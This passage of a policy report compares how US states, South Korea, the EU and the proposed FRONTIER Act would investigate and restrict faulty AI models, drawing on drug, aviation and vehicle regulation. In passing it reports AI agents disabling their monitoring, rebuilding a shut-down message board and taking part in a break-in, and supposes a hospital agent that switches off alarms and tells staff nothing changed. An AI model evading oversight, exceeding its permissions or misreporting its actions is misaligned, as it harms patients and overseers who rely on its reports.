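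OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The Anthropic incidents give this some support, but other companies' failures do not show that OpenAI's tests were safe or its promises accurate. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals.

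Those publications could now hurt OpenAI in court. Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure about agents disabling their monitoring and a later research report, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. If a company's disclosures can be used against it, other companies have a reason to publish less. NASA's confidential reporting system deals with the same problem for pilots, but AI companies have no equivalent.

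## Laws and bills outside the European Union, 2025 to December 2026

California sued OpenAI under general laws, although it already had SB 53, a statute written for advanced AI. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents but doesn't let officials examine a model or order a fix. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027. South Korean officials can inspect a company's records and order it to correct a violation. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Congress has not passed, contains the fullest American set of escalating powers.

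### Three state laws

SB 53 covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The public cannot obtain the reports. CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators and the governor will see them, perhaps with trade secrets removed, and that the office will produce its first summary of incidents in 2027.

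Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to clarify it. Amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought the act closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive reports under the act and write detailed rules.

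Illinois followed in July 2026 and became the first state to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
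| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Report of an imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
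| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Power to test a model or order a fix | None | None explicit | None |

New York's deadline is better designed than the FAA's 24-hour rule because a company gains nothing by putting off deciding whether an incident has occurred. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

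The New York law also lets the Attorney General seek penalties when a large developer violates its own published safety framework, which could include skipping a test it promised to run. But developers write these frameworks themselves, and a developer that promises little is less likely to violate its framework.

Illinois audits have a similar weakness. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must have experience with frontier models and no financial conflicts, and must report on the company's internal controls and its compliance with the Act. An auditor could find that a company had complied even though its model was dangerous. The Attorney General receives only a redacted copy of the report, within 30 days after the company receives the report.

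The penalties are small for the companies concerned. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined about $300 million under the EU's AI Act, but $3 million for a repeat violation in New York.

### Would the states have heard about Hugging Face?

None of the state laws would clearly have required OpenAI to report the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt. Under New York's and California's definitions, loss of control over a model or theft of its weights is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

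Another trigger covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents might have met this trigger when they rebuilt a message board that the company had shut down. The trigger excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it, but OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception, so a state could argue that the exclusion did not apply. A company's lawyers would probably need more than 72 hours to settle that question.

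### Fact-finding in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. If the Ministry of Science and ICT suspects a violation or receives a complaint about one, it can demand materials from the company and send officials to its premises to examine records. If the ministry finds a violation, it can order the company to stop or correct it. The Act does not explicitly give the ministry the right to test a model or see its weights.

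The ministry can open a case only if it suspects a breach of a particular duty, such as telling users that they are dealing with AI. It could not open one just because a chatbot gave an asthma patient bad advice, unless the product fell into the Act's "high-impact" category, which includes some medical uses.

The weakest part is the fine for ignoring an order, at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which a large company might rather pay than comply. The ministry has also promised at least a year without fines, and planned to investigate during that time only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths. That gives small companies time to adapt, but it also means nobody will know for a while how the ministry would use its powers against a reluctant developer.

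### The FRONTIER Act's ladder

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack two days earlier. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to run most of its oversight system.

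The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require every developer of a model above 10²⁶ calculations to report incidents. "Very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation. This is an outside body that the Under Secretary licenses to assess them.

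| Step | Trigger | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | The developer reports to the Under Secretary | 72 hours |
| Regular assessment | None | The verifier examines the developer's safety work | At least every six months |
| Extra assessment | The Under Secretary considers it necessary, for instance after an incident | The developer must obtain one, or the verifier must report | None |
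| Supplemental report | The verifier decides that its earlier conclusions no longer hold | The verifier reports, the developer answers, and the verifier judges the answer | 7 days for each |
| Referral | The verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk | The verifier refers the case to the Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours |
| Provisional order | The Secretary makes a preliminary determination of such a risk | The Secretary suspends or restricts the model | Lapses after 45 days at most |
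| Final order | The Secretary makes a written finding of such a risk | The suspension or restriction continues | 90 days, renewable |

The bill defines an incident more broadly than New York does. Loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would have had to report the break-in. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that an earlier draft had allowed 15 days for reporting. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. A company that broke the reporting rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

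### What the verifiers could see

Verifiers would have a right to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else they reasonably needed for the assessment. This right is much stronger than the access METR had at OpenAI. The clause does not mention model weights, but a verifier could ask for them if the assessment required it. A company could impose security rules only if it tailored them narrowly to protect its secrets, and the verifier would have to describe any important limit on its access.

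The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. That resembles a defect standard, since a company could follow its own plan and still fail. But the bill counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon, acted harmfully without human oversight, or escaped control. Bad asthma advice would not qualify, however many patients received it, because each conversation is a separate incident.

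Companies would choose their verifiers, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified prove inadequately protected. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the failure and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make. This is a clever incentive, but it could also tempt verifiers to list every conceivable problem. The threat of losing the licence would matter more because the bill shields verifiers from nearly all lawsuits by requiring victims to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence.

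If a verifier learned that a new version of a model could evade its developer's monitoring, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report to the developer and the Under Secretary. The developer would have seven days to explain its plans, and the verifier would have another seven to judge them. The Under Secretary would receive the result no later than 28 days after the verifier reached its new conclusion. This pace is sensible for products that change within weeks. The weakness is that there is no limit on how long a verifier may take to reach that conclusion, and no deadline for an extra assessment.

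Government officials would depend heavily on the verifiers. The Under Secretary and the US Attorney General could demand the unredacted assessment and its supporting materials, but the bill gives them no general power to test a model themselves. Companies and verifiers would have to keep those documents for at least five years, but developers would not have to keep old versions of their models. An investigator with the full report on a failure might therefore have no model on which to reproduce it.

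### Forty-five days

The bill's interim measure is an emergency order, which the Secretary of Commerce could use to suspend a model's development, release or internal use, or to restrict only certain users or functions. The FAA did not consider a similarly narrow order for the 737 MAX. Because the power covers internal use, it would also have applied to OpenAI's unreleased research model, which the EU's AI Act may exempt.

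An order would apply to modified versions of the model, unless the Secretary decided otherwise, and to new models trained in substantial part on its outputs or weights. A developer could not escape the order by releasing an update, whereas carmakers can escape by changing software before NHTSA reaches a finding. The order would not bind third parties who had already downloaded the weights, unless they knew about the order and were acting with the developer.

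Before issuing an order, the Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip both if the danger was too imminent. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it. Every order would have to state the criteria for lifting it. If the company applied to have it lifted, the Secretary would have 14 days to answer.

A company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. If the company asks on the day it receives the provisional order, the Secretary must decide by day 30, and the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision.

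If the Secretary missed the deadline, the restriction would end, and a second provisional order would need materially different facts. These rules would protect companies against repeated temporary bans. But a new office would have only about six weeks to establish a risk of mass casualties, and the company might have little reason to help. A final order could then run for 90 days at a time, but each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts.

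At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order and must give the company all the information behind it. But the Secretary also decides the outcome, or chooses the officer who conducts the hearing. Apart from constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, so an order that lapses after 45 days might never come before a judge. An independent check on whether there is an emergency, like the NTSB's in aviation, would improve the bill without slowing the first order.

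Breaking an emergency order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

### The missing middle step

In the July bill, a verifier can recommend corrections, and the developer must describe what it will do about them. The developer faces penalties for not answering or for misrepresenting the facts in its report to the Under Secretary, but not for an inadequate answer alone. If the verifier finds the answer inadequate, the government cannot directly order the fix until the danger becomes an imminent catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary could tighten the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but that requires a public rulemaking and would apply to every large developer.

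*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* similarly argues that the government would learn a lot but could act only on large events. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, for example, and the Under Secretary could have ordered an extra assessment. But an emergency order would have been hard to justify, because intruders who reached five customer datasets were probably a long way from causing $1 billion in damage.

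Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November 2026, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). Under the revised bill, the government would assign the evaluators and could issue specific corrective orders, filling the gap between a recommendation and a shutdown. After the break-in, for example, officials could have told OpenAI, without anyone having to predict 50 deaths, to isolate its test computers properly and store agents' records where the agents could not alter them.

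Having the government assign evaluators would address the concern that companies would choose lenient verifiers. It would also add to the government's work, and qualified evaluators are scarce. If officials took months to assign one, they could lose the speed that the seven-day exchanges are meant to provide. The value of a corrective order will depend on details found only in the full text, such as how much evidence it requires and how quickly a company must comply.

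### Other federal proposals

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a narrower shutdown power on the same day that the FRONTIER Act appeared. Their bill, described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), would require companies to be able to switch off their most powerful models. In emergencies such as a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. A company without the switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order up to $20 million.

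Requiring the switch in advance is useful because the FRONTIER Act's orders would have little effect if a company could not carry them out. But the two bills don't fit together well, because the FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. A separate Homeland Security power would survive only if Congress expressly linked the two.

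In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Anthropic, the government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. If a law had let officials restrict one dangerous function, the models might have stayed available for other uses.

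Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, want an AI Safety Board and access to models 45 days before release. That would be enough time for one round of testing of the length suggested in the EU's code of practice, but would leave only about two weeks to fix a fault and retest the model. Outside evaluators have often had much less time. A board modelled on the NTSB, with no power to give orders, would complement the FRONTIER Act rather than replace it.

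Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Commerce Committee chair) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) have discussed a stronger bill. Their draft would require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have.

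### The case against compulsion

The White House prefers voluntary cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites companies to give the government access to certain advanced models before release. Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) notes that earlier drafts set the access period at 90 days and the final order cut it to 30. The order expressly rejects compulsory licensing or approval before release.

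The FRONTIER Act's supporters have a partial answer, because the bill licenses verifiers and does not require anyone to approve a model before release. But a large developer would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to operate a frontier model. This requirement is much lighter than a licence because the bill gives officials no general power to refuse the filing, though opponents could reasonably see it as a first step towards licensing. The Senate draft's power to block releases is much harder to reconcile with the White House's position.

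A voluntary accord followed on 29 September, and in December six companies agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors. Such arrangements can start without the 180 days that the FRONTIER Act allows for writing rules, but companies can leave them without breaking a law.

Cruz has long argued for light regulation and a single national policy. In 2025 he championed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to one. He has since moved towards federal rules on catastrophic risk, but Stan reports that he describes his work with Thune and Klobuchar as addressing biological and nuclear threats. A law confined to those threats would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Klobuchar insists that any agreement require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. The main dispute in the talks is over who runs the tests.

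The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is partly justified, because a company may have to report one incident to several offices with different deadlines. But the three laws are very similar, and New York's office can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, provided the company sends it copies of the reports.

The FRONTIER Act would go further and override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to this and to the bill giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does let members of the public report incidents confidentially, which would help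 an employee who saw a model escape but not one who saw a company mislead its verifier.

The July text sets no delay for overriding state laws, but gives the Under Secretary 180 days to set up the federal reporting system. If courts read the clause as Trahan's summary does, developers could have no working duty to report incidents to either the state or federal government for up to six months. The duty to retain a verifier would begin no earlier than a year after the first verifier received a licence. Congress could remove the gap by keeping the state duties in force until the federal ones start. California's lawsuit would probably survive either way, because the bill does not override generally applicable laws.

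### Before the new Congress

Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed in August for a September markup, the committee session in which members amend a bill and vote on it. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that he also wanted new rules on containing models, in response to the break-in. In the Senate, Cruz cancelled a markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. In September he said his committee might hold one.

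None of the federal bills appears to have passed either chamber by 5 December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its unfinished bills expire with it, so Trahan and the other sponsors would have to introduce theirs again. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

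## Steps and deadlines compared, December 2026

None of the five sets of rules in the table below includes every step of a full investigation, and none limits how long the whole investigation may take. The drug, aviation and vehicle columns describe American law. The AI Act column covers general-purpose models, for which the Commission's procedural rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The last column describes the FRONTIER Act as introduced. The House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and even committee approval would not guarantee a vote. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

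| Step | Drugs | Aviation | Vehicles | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 15 days for a serious, unexpected reaction | 24 hours after the maker determines that a failure occurred | 5 working days after the maker knows, or should know, of a defect | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Preserve evidence | Missing: a duty to keep trial data while the drug is on sale | After an accident, the operator must keep wreckage, recordings and records | Makers must keep safety records. Missing: a duty to keep old software | Missing for models; the AI Office can order it for AI systems it supervises | Assessments for 5 years. Missing: a duty to keep old models |
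| Demand documents | Yes, no general deadline | Subpoena, no fixed deadline | Deadline in each request, often about six weeks | Deadline in each request | Verifiers' reports and supporting papers only |
| Get access | Inspectors can enter factories | Reinspection at any time | Inspection of vehicles and parts | Up to the weights; deadline in each decision | Verifiers only. Missing: access for officials |
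| Test | FDA can order the company to run studies | By FAA engineers, no deadline | At NHTSA's own centre; targets of 8 and 18 months for the two stages | By the Commission or its experts, no deadline | By verifiers, at least every six months |
| Restrict temporarily | Mostly missing: imminent hazards and controlled substances only | At once, no automatic expiry | Missing | On an apparent breach, no automatic expiry | 45 days, then 90 at a time |
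| Order a fix | Label change by about day 75. Missing: recall of most drugs | Binding directive | Recall order, no deadline for reaching it | Yes, no deadline | Missing, except in an emergency |
| Check the fix | FDA reviews the new label | FAA approves the repair method | Recall query, target of 8 months | Can reopen a closed case, no deadline | Extra assessment on request, no deadline |

The evidence row has the most gaps. Older regulators could tolerate these gaps because a car or a pill usually still exists when the investigator arrives, but an AI provider can replace a model overnight.

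The Commission is better equipped to check a fix than the table shows. Its regulation provides for real-time or near real-time information through an API, and the Commission decides how and for how long the provider must share it. Officials could use this information to see whether a corrected model still fails in use.

### One fault on five timetables

Suppose a company releases an AI agent that manages hospital computer systems on 23 April 2026. That same day, researchers report that the agent sometimes switches off patient alarms and tells staff that nothing has changed. Assume that the fault is serious enough to fall under every regime and that everyone takes all the time allowed.

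Under NHTSA's targets, the preliminary evaluation would end on 23 December 2026 and the engineering analysis on 23 June 2028, 26 months after the report. If the case had begun with a petition, the engineering analysis would end in October 2028. NHTSA would still have to request or order a recall, and checking the remedy could take another eight months.

FDA's label procedure would be much quicker. FDA could order a warning by 7 July 2026, and the company would have it on its website by 16 August. But a warning would not stop the agent from switching off alarms. If FDA instead tried to withdraw the product at the pace of the Makena case, it would finish in May 2030.

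Aviation officials could ground the agent on the first day. If the company disputed that there was an emergency, the NTSB would rule on that question within about a week and decide the full appeal by late June. No rule sets a deadline for designing and approving a fix, which took 616 days for the 737 MAX.

In Europe, a provider that had signed the Code of Practice would have to report any serious harm by 8 May if it learned of its model's role on the first day. The Commission could restrict the model within weeks if it found an apparent breach. Otherwise, the length of the case would depend on deadlines the Commission sets for itself. In the Hugging Face case, the Commission had not announced an evaluation 147 days after the attack began.

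Under the FRONTIER Act, a report would be due by 26 April. If the Secretary of Commerce issued a provisional order that day, it would lapse on 10 June, and a final order issued on 10 June would run until 8 September. Without an emergency, a much weaker procedure would apply. After a regular assessment, the U.S. House text would give the developer 14 days to answer the verifier's recommendations and 30 days to report to the government. The government could not then order the fix.

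OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, initially for selected customers (Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026)). That was 133 days after GPT-5.5, and the GPT-5.6 models had become generally available nearly two months before Astra, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. At two releases in 133 days, or one every 67 days, OpenAI would release about a dozen more models during the 26 months of a vehicle investigation.

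Anthropic released models even faster. Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 5* (2026) reports four Claude 5 models in less than two months. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, led one ranking for about a week before Claude Fable 5 overtook it (*Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*).

Business customers often keep using a model for months after a new one is released, but many ordinary users get the new default. Anthropic made Claude Opus 5 the default for Max subscribers on the day it came out (*Introducing Claude Opus 5*). In the example, only a grounding, an interim measure or a provisional order would reliably take effect before the next model arrived.

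### Keeping logs and old versions

Aviation has the best rule to copy for preserving evidence. American regulations require an aircraft's operator to preserve the wreckage, recordings and maintenance records after an accident until the NTSB takes custody or releases them. The duty begins before any official makes a request. An equivalent duty for AI could begin when a provider reports an incident or learns that a regulator has opened a case.

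Storing the model is cheap, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. The provider would also have to keep the system prompt, the filters, the connected tools and the software that ran the model, because an investigator with only the weights might not be able to reproduce the fault. Running the old model again is much more expensive, but would be necessary only if the regulator asked for a test.

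Logs are a harder case. If OpenAI had deleted its agents' records after 30 days, the last evidence of the attack on Hugging Face would have disappeared nearly two weeks before the AI Office sent its first requests on day 44. The records survived, but no rule for models clearly guaranteed that they would.

An order to keep everything also has drawbacks. In May 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments to users who had nothing to do with the dispute. Its duty to keep preserving new conversations ended that September. The order was quick and effective, but it also made OpenAI retain private conversations belonging to millions of people.

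A narrower order would protect more people's privacy but would let the provider decide which records looked relevant, as OpenAI did at first with METR. The best compromise is probably for the provider to keep all the records for a few weeks, sealed so that nobody can read them, while the regulator works out what it needs. The provider could then delete the rest.

### Orders that expire

A temporary restriction should expire unless the regulator justifies it again. Otherwise a company could lose its product indefinitely even if no one had established a defect. The EU's interim measures lack this protection. The FRONTIER Act includes it, but its 45-day limit is stricter than it appears.

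If a developer asks for a hearing on the day it receives a provisional order, the Secretary must decide by day 30. A test lasting 20 business days, the minimum that the EU's code of practice suggests for most evaluations, would end on day 28 if it started immediately, leaving two days to interpret the results. The Secretary can issue the provisional order without a technical assessment, but the department must apply any relevant methods it has published before making the finding for a final order.

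The bill also doesn't pause the deadline while a developer withholds evidence. A company that delayed access for two weeks could make a proper test impossible. Congress could fix this by not counting the days on which a developer fails to provide what the regulator has lawfully demanded.

Expiry is a bad rule for the investigation itself, because almost all the NHTSA cases in the auditors' older sample would have ended without a conclusion if they had lapsed at their targets. According to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, the auditors instead recommended that NHTSA staff justify continuing or closing a case that exceeds its target. If the agency also published those reasons, outsiders could judge whether a case ran late because it was difficult or because the agency had neglected it.

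### Going back to an earlier version

Returning to the previous version is the quickest remedy for a fault introduced by an update. OpenAI reported that rolling back the GPT-4o update that made the model flattering took about 24 hours. The regulator can order a rollback without designing a fix or waiting for engineers to find the cause, as long as it knows that the older version is safer.

If a new model fails dangerously in one of every 100 relevant conversations and the old one in one of every 200, an investigator would need about 4,700 tests of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A regulator could act on a much smaller test if the update had caused a large jump in failures.

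The older version may also have problems that the update fixed, such as a security weakness that attackers now know about. Customers may have built products that depend on the new version. If the fault comes from training that both versions share, going back won't fix it.

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could still make good use of this remedy. The order must describe any corrective action that could remove the danger, and it can base a restriction on which safeguards are missing. The Secretary could therefore prohibit the new version from controlling hospital alarms while allowing the old one to continue. This would work only if the company had kept the old version in working order, which the bill does not require.

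### One case for a family of models

A regulator can avoid investigating an obsolete version by defining the case from the start to include later versions, much as the FRONTIER Act does for emergency orders.

Deciding which models are related is difficult. Product names are a poor guide. Tesla, for example, kept the name Full Self-Driving after replacing much of the software. A definition based on shared weights would miss a new model that learned the same fault from the same training data.

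A practical rule would be to add a later version to an open case if it fails in the same way. While the case was open, the provider would have to run the regulator's test on each new version before releasing it and send in the results. A version that passed could be released. This would take little extra work, since the test would already exist, but the regulator would need to keep some of its questions secret.

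The presumption that a family shares a fault shouldn't be permanent. A hospital that has retrained its copy of the agent never to touch alarms, for example, should be able to prove this and leave the case.

### Change plans agreed in advance

American medical device law already lets FDA approve planned updates in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains that a company can submit a plan describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and check them, and their expected effects. FDA reviews the plan with the device's application. The company can then make those changes without applying again each time.

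*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for finding patients with the disease and for ruling it out in others. The developers also had to show that it was no worse than the previous version for different groups of patients. The final test used only patients who were not in the training data.

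Such plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices that FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%). Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices, which usually perform a narrow task and give a result that doctors can check.

The European Commission proposed adding these plans to EU medical device law in December 2025. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the idea but points out that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee when it applies. Under the current rules, an update may require a new assessment, so manufacturers often sell devices with a model that never changes. One of the paper's authors works for Philips, a medical device maker, but the criticism would apply even more strongly to general chatbots, since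 OpenAI could hardly have listed in April everything that GPT-6 Astra would do in September.

Change plans may work better for emergencies than for ordinary development. A provider and a regulator could agree before release how to disable a function, which older version to restore and which tests to run afterwards. If the hospital agent failed, they would not have to negotiate these points while patients were at risk. The plan could also list changes that the provider may make during an investigation only after saving the old version.

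### What should set a deadline

How quickly a regulator should act depends on how much harm each day of delay is likely to cause and how much harm the restriction would do. Suppose a suspected fault, if it is real, seriously injures two people a day. Switching the model off would cause one serious injury every two days, because people would lose a tool that helps them. Switching it off does more good than harm if the chance that the fault is real is above 25%, because at 25% either choice leads to an expected half an injury a day.

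If the regulator can block the faulty function alone, and doing so causes one injury every 20 days, the threshold falls to 2.5%. Regulators will rarely have figures this neat, but the calculation shows why a narrow order can rest on much weaker evidence than a total ban.

The first number, harm per day, depends on how many people will soon be using the product as well as how many use it now. The FAA had to make a similar judgement about the growing 737 MAX fleet, but airlines add aircraft over months, while a chatbot update can reach every user within a day.

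Reversibility favours acting early, because a death is permanent and a provider can usually switch a model back on. But a long restriction can also do lasting damage to a company, as Cruise's suspension probably did.

A deadline for testing must allow at least as long as a competent test takes. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 conversations, 3,000 realistic tests give about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A computer sending ten prompts a minute could run them in five hours. If a doctor took five minutes to judge each answer, the reading would take 250 hours, or a little over a week for a team of five. Comparing two versions with 4,700 tests each would take the same team about four weeks.

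AI systems could grade the answers faster, but the dispute over how to score ChatGPT Health's advice suggests that doctors would still have to check many of them. A deadline of a few days for a full test would therefore mostly produce bad tests. It would be reasonable to require companies to save the evidence within a day, because this takes little effort and doesn't require a finding first.

### The case against speed

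Fast tests make more mistakes. If ten of every 100 suspected defects are real, a quick test that catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 20% of the harmless products would flag eight real defects and 18 false ones, so more than two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. Retesting the flagged products with an equally accurate test, whose errors were unrelated to those of the first, would leave about six real defects and four false ones. Taylor and colleagues' auditors wrongly flagged every harmless model they tested.

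The number of false alarms matters less if each one imposes only a small burden. Saving logs for 18 harmless products would be a minor burden on their makers, but suspending all 18 would be a serious injustice. This supports short deadlines for the early steps and more time, or a second test, before the severe ones. The argument is weaker when the danger is large enough to justify suspending a product after the first test.

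Companies also need time to defend themselves. Tesla's review of its traffic-violation records would have taken 28 days at the pace it reported. A two-week deadline would have forced the company either to miss the date or to send unsorted documents for NHTSA to read. A regulator could ask for a random sample of a few hundred records within days, then set a later date for the rest.

The fairest way to handle urgent restrictions is to review them quickly and independently afterwards, as aviation does with its five-day ruling. The EU's minimum of 21 days to answer preliminary findings seems right for fines, because delaying a fine creates no danger. The Commission can ignore evidence that arrives after the deadline, so it can prevent endless replies.

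Staffing is the hardest objection to answer. If the AI Office's new staff formed seven teams and each test took a team four weeks, testing the 80 or more incidents that OpenAI reportedly acknowledged would take about 11 months. If a law required every incident to be tested within four weeks, staff would either miss the deadline, as NHTSA missed its targets, or rush the work.

A regulator with few staff can meet a short deadline for deciding whether to investigate if it is allowed to decline with brief reasons. It can also require providers to run the first test and then check a sample of the results itself. More money would help, but qualified testers are scarce.

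A sudden restriction may harm people who depend on a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company brought the older model back for paying customers within days. Some users had come to rely on it for companionship. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for nearly three weeks in June 2026, businesses that had built services on it had to find a substitute or wait.

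Regulators can reduce this harm by restricting one function, letting customers return to an earlier version, or giving hospitals and similar users a few days to switch. None of these would help if the dangerous function were the one people relied on. The regulator would then have to weigh the harm of leaving it available against the harm of withdrawing it, as FDA does when it decides whether a risky drug should stay on sale.

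### Models that anyone can download

Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. The FDA could recover almost all of the poisonous 1937 medicine because each bottle was a physical object. If 100,000 people downloaded a model and 99% of them deleted it on request, 1,000 copies would remain, and each owner could make more.

Published weights make the early steps easier. An investigator needs no permission to examine them, and many researchers can test the same version at once. The provider can't destroy the evidence by replacing the model. But evidence about use is missing, because people who run a model on their own computers send no logs to its developer. A regulator could learn exactly how the model fails and still be unable to estimate how many people it has harmed.

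The later steps lose most of their effect once a model's weights are public. A regulator can order the developer to stop distributing the faulty version, publish a corrected one and warn users. It can also ask platforms such as Hugging Face to remove the old files, or order them to if the law allows. These measures slow the spread and help people who want a safe version, but they do little about someone who prefers the dangerous one, because the old weights still work.

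Regulators can do more about the businesses that run these models for others. Most users of a downloadable model reach it through an app or a cloud service, and the operator can add a filter, install the corrected version or shut the service down. In the hospital example, officials could order each company selling the agent to disconnect it from patient alarms. They would first have to find those companies, which may be hard, as NHTSA has struggled to find the cars with DTN inflators.

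For the most dangerous faults, the useful deadline therefore falls before release. The FRONTIER Act takes a small step in this direction. Releasing a model's weights can count as a "substantial modification", which requires the developer to publish a report on the model, including the results of its catastrophic risk assessments, no later than the release. But the bill sets no waiting period, so people might download the weights before a regulator has read the report.

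Requiring access 45 days before release, as three senators have proposed, would leave time to find some faults while the developer could still keep the weights private. But it would delay models that researchers and small companies use because they can inspect and adapt them, and a developer outside the country might ignore the rule. The delay is easiest to justify for models powerful enough to help with a mass-casualty attack. For an ordinary fault, such as bad asthma advice, regulators would do better to test the apps that patients use.
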